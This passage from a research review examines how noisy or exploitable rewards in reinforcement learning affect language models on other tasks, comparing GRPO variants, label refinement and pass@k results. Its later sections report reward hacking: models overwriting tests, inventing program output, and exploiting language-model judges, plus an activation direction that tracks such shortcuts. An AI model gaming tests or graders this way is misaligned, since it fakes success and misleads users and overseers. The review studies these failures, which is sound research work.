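ARC-C scores can fall sharply even when the noise rate does not rise. In a control run, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on randomly selected examples from the dataset with 50% active labels, which leaves the expected share of wrong labels unchanged. The average on mathematics fell by only 0.7 points, but ARC-C fell from 73.9 to 45.6, almost as much as in Cai and colleagues' result. Fewer distinct examples or an unlucky run could have caused the drop.

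### Repairing the labels

Yang and colleagues' Online Label Refinement replaces suspect labels with majority answers. Across the five noise levels, it raised the average score on the three other tasks by a mean of 3.3 points with inactive labels and 4.6 points with active ones.

The gain is more convincing with active labels than with inactive ones. At 50% noise, refinement with active labels improved the average by 1.2 to 8.6 points across all the slope thresholds and starting times tested. With inactive labels, the chosen settings raised the average by 3.8 points, but the alternatives changed it by between −1.0 and +1.6 points. This difference makes sense because replacing an active label stops a harmful reward, whereas replacing an inactive one only adds another usable problem.

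However, with 50% active labels, two simpler methods did better than label repair on these tasks, though worse on mathematics.

| Training with 50% active labels | Other tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO with label refinement | 53.9 | 41.9 |
| GRPO with a confidence penalty | 56.2 | 36.6 |
| TTRL, which ignores the labels | 57.7 | 36.9 |

The confidence penalty discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one token. Its success suggests that overconfidence causes part of the loss on other tasks. Directly rewarding confidence lowered the average to 22.3, below the untrained model's, which supports this explanation. But label smoothing, which also discourages overconfidence, lowered the average by 6.7 points, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation.

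### The cost of training without added noise

Reinforcement learning can reduce performance on other tasks even without added errors in the rewards. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on IFEval, SynLogic and GPQA.

| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 16.4 | 57.9 |
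| GRPO with a KL penalty | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 18.1 | 61.7 |
| F-GRPO | 19.2 | 63.3 |
| DS-GRPO | 17.9 | 68.3 |

GRPO nearly doubled pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 14.8 points, more than twice its 6.4-point drop on mathematics. Researchers who trained only with noisy rewards and compared the result with the untrained model could easily mistake this loss for an effect of the noise.

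A training method that does better on mathematics can also do worse on other tasks. DAPO beat GRPO on mathematics pass@1 with all three models in the study, by 1.3 to 5.2 points, but scored 1.4 to 1.6 points lower on the three other tasks. IFEval scores fell with every model, by up to 8.0 points.

F-GRPO, which gives less weight to prompts that the model already solves often, recovered half of GRPO's loss in pass@256. Across three models and three algorithms, this weighting raised pass@256 on the other tasks in all nine comparisons, by 4.1 points on average, and raised pass@1 in seven. Plyusov and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics, IFEval and GPQA. The weighting improved both measures in these tests with all three algorithms, by 0.4 to 4.1 points for pass@1 and 0.8 to 3.3 points for pass@256.

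Smaller updates explain less of F-GRPO's gain on tasks outside the training distribution than of its gain on mathematics. Lowering GRPO's learning rate recovered most of F-GRPO's gain in pass@256 on mathematics, but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points F-GRPO gained on the other tasks.

Pass@256 is hard to interpret on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would almost certainly hit the right one within 256 attempts, yet the GRPO-trained model reached only 46.2% on GPQA. If the test kept the usual four options, many of the model's attempts must have repeated the same wrong answer or given no readable answer. A higher score may therefore mean only that the model varies its guesses more.

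### Rare successes and extreme rewards

F-GRPO changes the weight of whole prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of rare successes. The unlikeliness reward, which favours the least probable correct answers to a prompt, comes closer to isolating it. Adding this reward to GRPO raised pass@1 on the other tasks by 1.0 point and pass@256 by 5.8 points. This suggests that reinforcing improbable correct answers in mathematics can preserve variety on other tasks, but the evidence is one comparison on one model.

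Plyusov and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions to which the untrained model assigned low probability. They measured how much training increased the negative log-likelihood of these solutions, so a larger number means a larger drop in probability.

| Training | Increase in negative log-likelihood | pass@256 on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.19 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.44 | 59.7 |
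| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.46 | 63.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 0.52 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.66 | 55.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.68 | 55.9 |

Models that kept more of their rare solutions generally kept more breadth on other tasks. However, a model that changed less during training would keep more of both, so this correlation does not show that losing rare solutions causes the loss of breadth. A better test would remove rare successes from some runs, match the total size of the updates across runs, and compare the models on other tasks.

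There is even less evidence about heavy-tailed rewards, which none of these experiments used. Kim designed the median baseline to resist outlier rewards, but no reward in those runs was extreme.

### Changed behaviour

These benchmarks measure only whether an answer is right, so they cannot show whether repeated false positives change a model's behavior in other ways. A model that learned to invent program output because the word "python" earned a reward might also invent results for a user. Finding out requires behavioral tests, such as those in Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production coding environments.

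A verifier that repeatedly accepts the same trick is more likely than one that makes random errors to affect performance on tasks outside the training distribution, because it rewards one habit that the model could carry over to those tasks.

Some results in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that learned exploits can spread more narrowly. In one study, six models were first trained on examples from another model, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. During reinforcement learning in an environment where they could overwrite the tests, two of the six began to hack within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true reward only levelled off. The study had too few models to show that the examples made hacking more common. The hacking also stayed within the same kind of task.

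An exploit can also work on an evaluator that was not used in training. In another study in the survey, models trained against language-model judges that reason before scoring produced answers that also received undeservedly high scores from the separate judge used to measure true quality. One of these models reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. A learned exploit can therefore look like real improvement on tests of other skills if those tests also rely on a language-model judge.

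Researchers compared a model's internal activations on contrasting pairs of sentences and extracted a direction associated with shortcuts. Activity along that direction tracked hacking during training on programming problems. When they reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it, the share of hacked solutions fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. This suggests that the model represents shortcuts in a form that is not tied to one programming trick, which could make it easier for cheating to spread to other behaviour, though the result does not show that it did.
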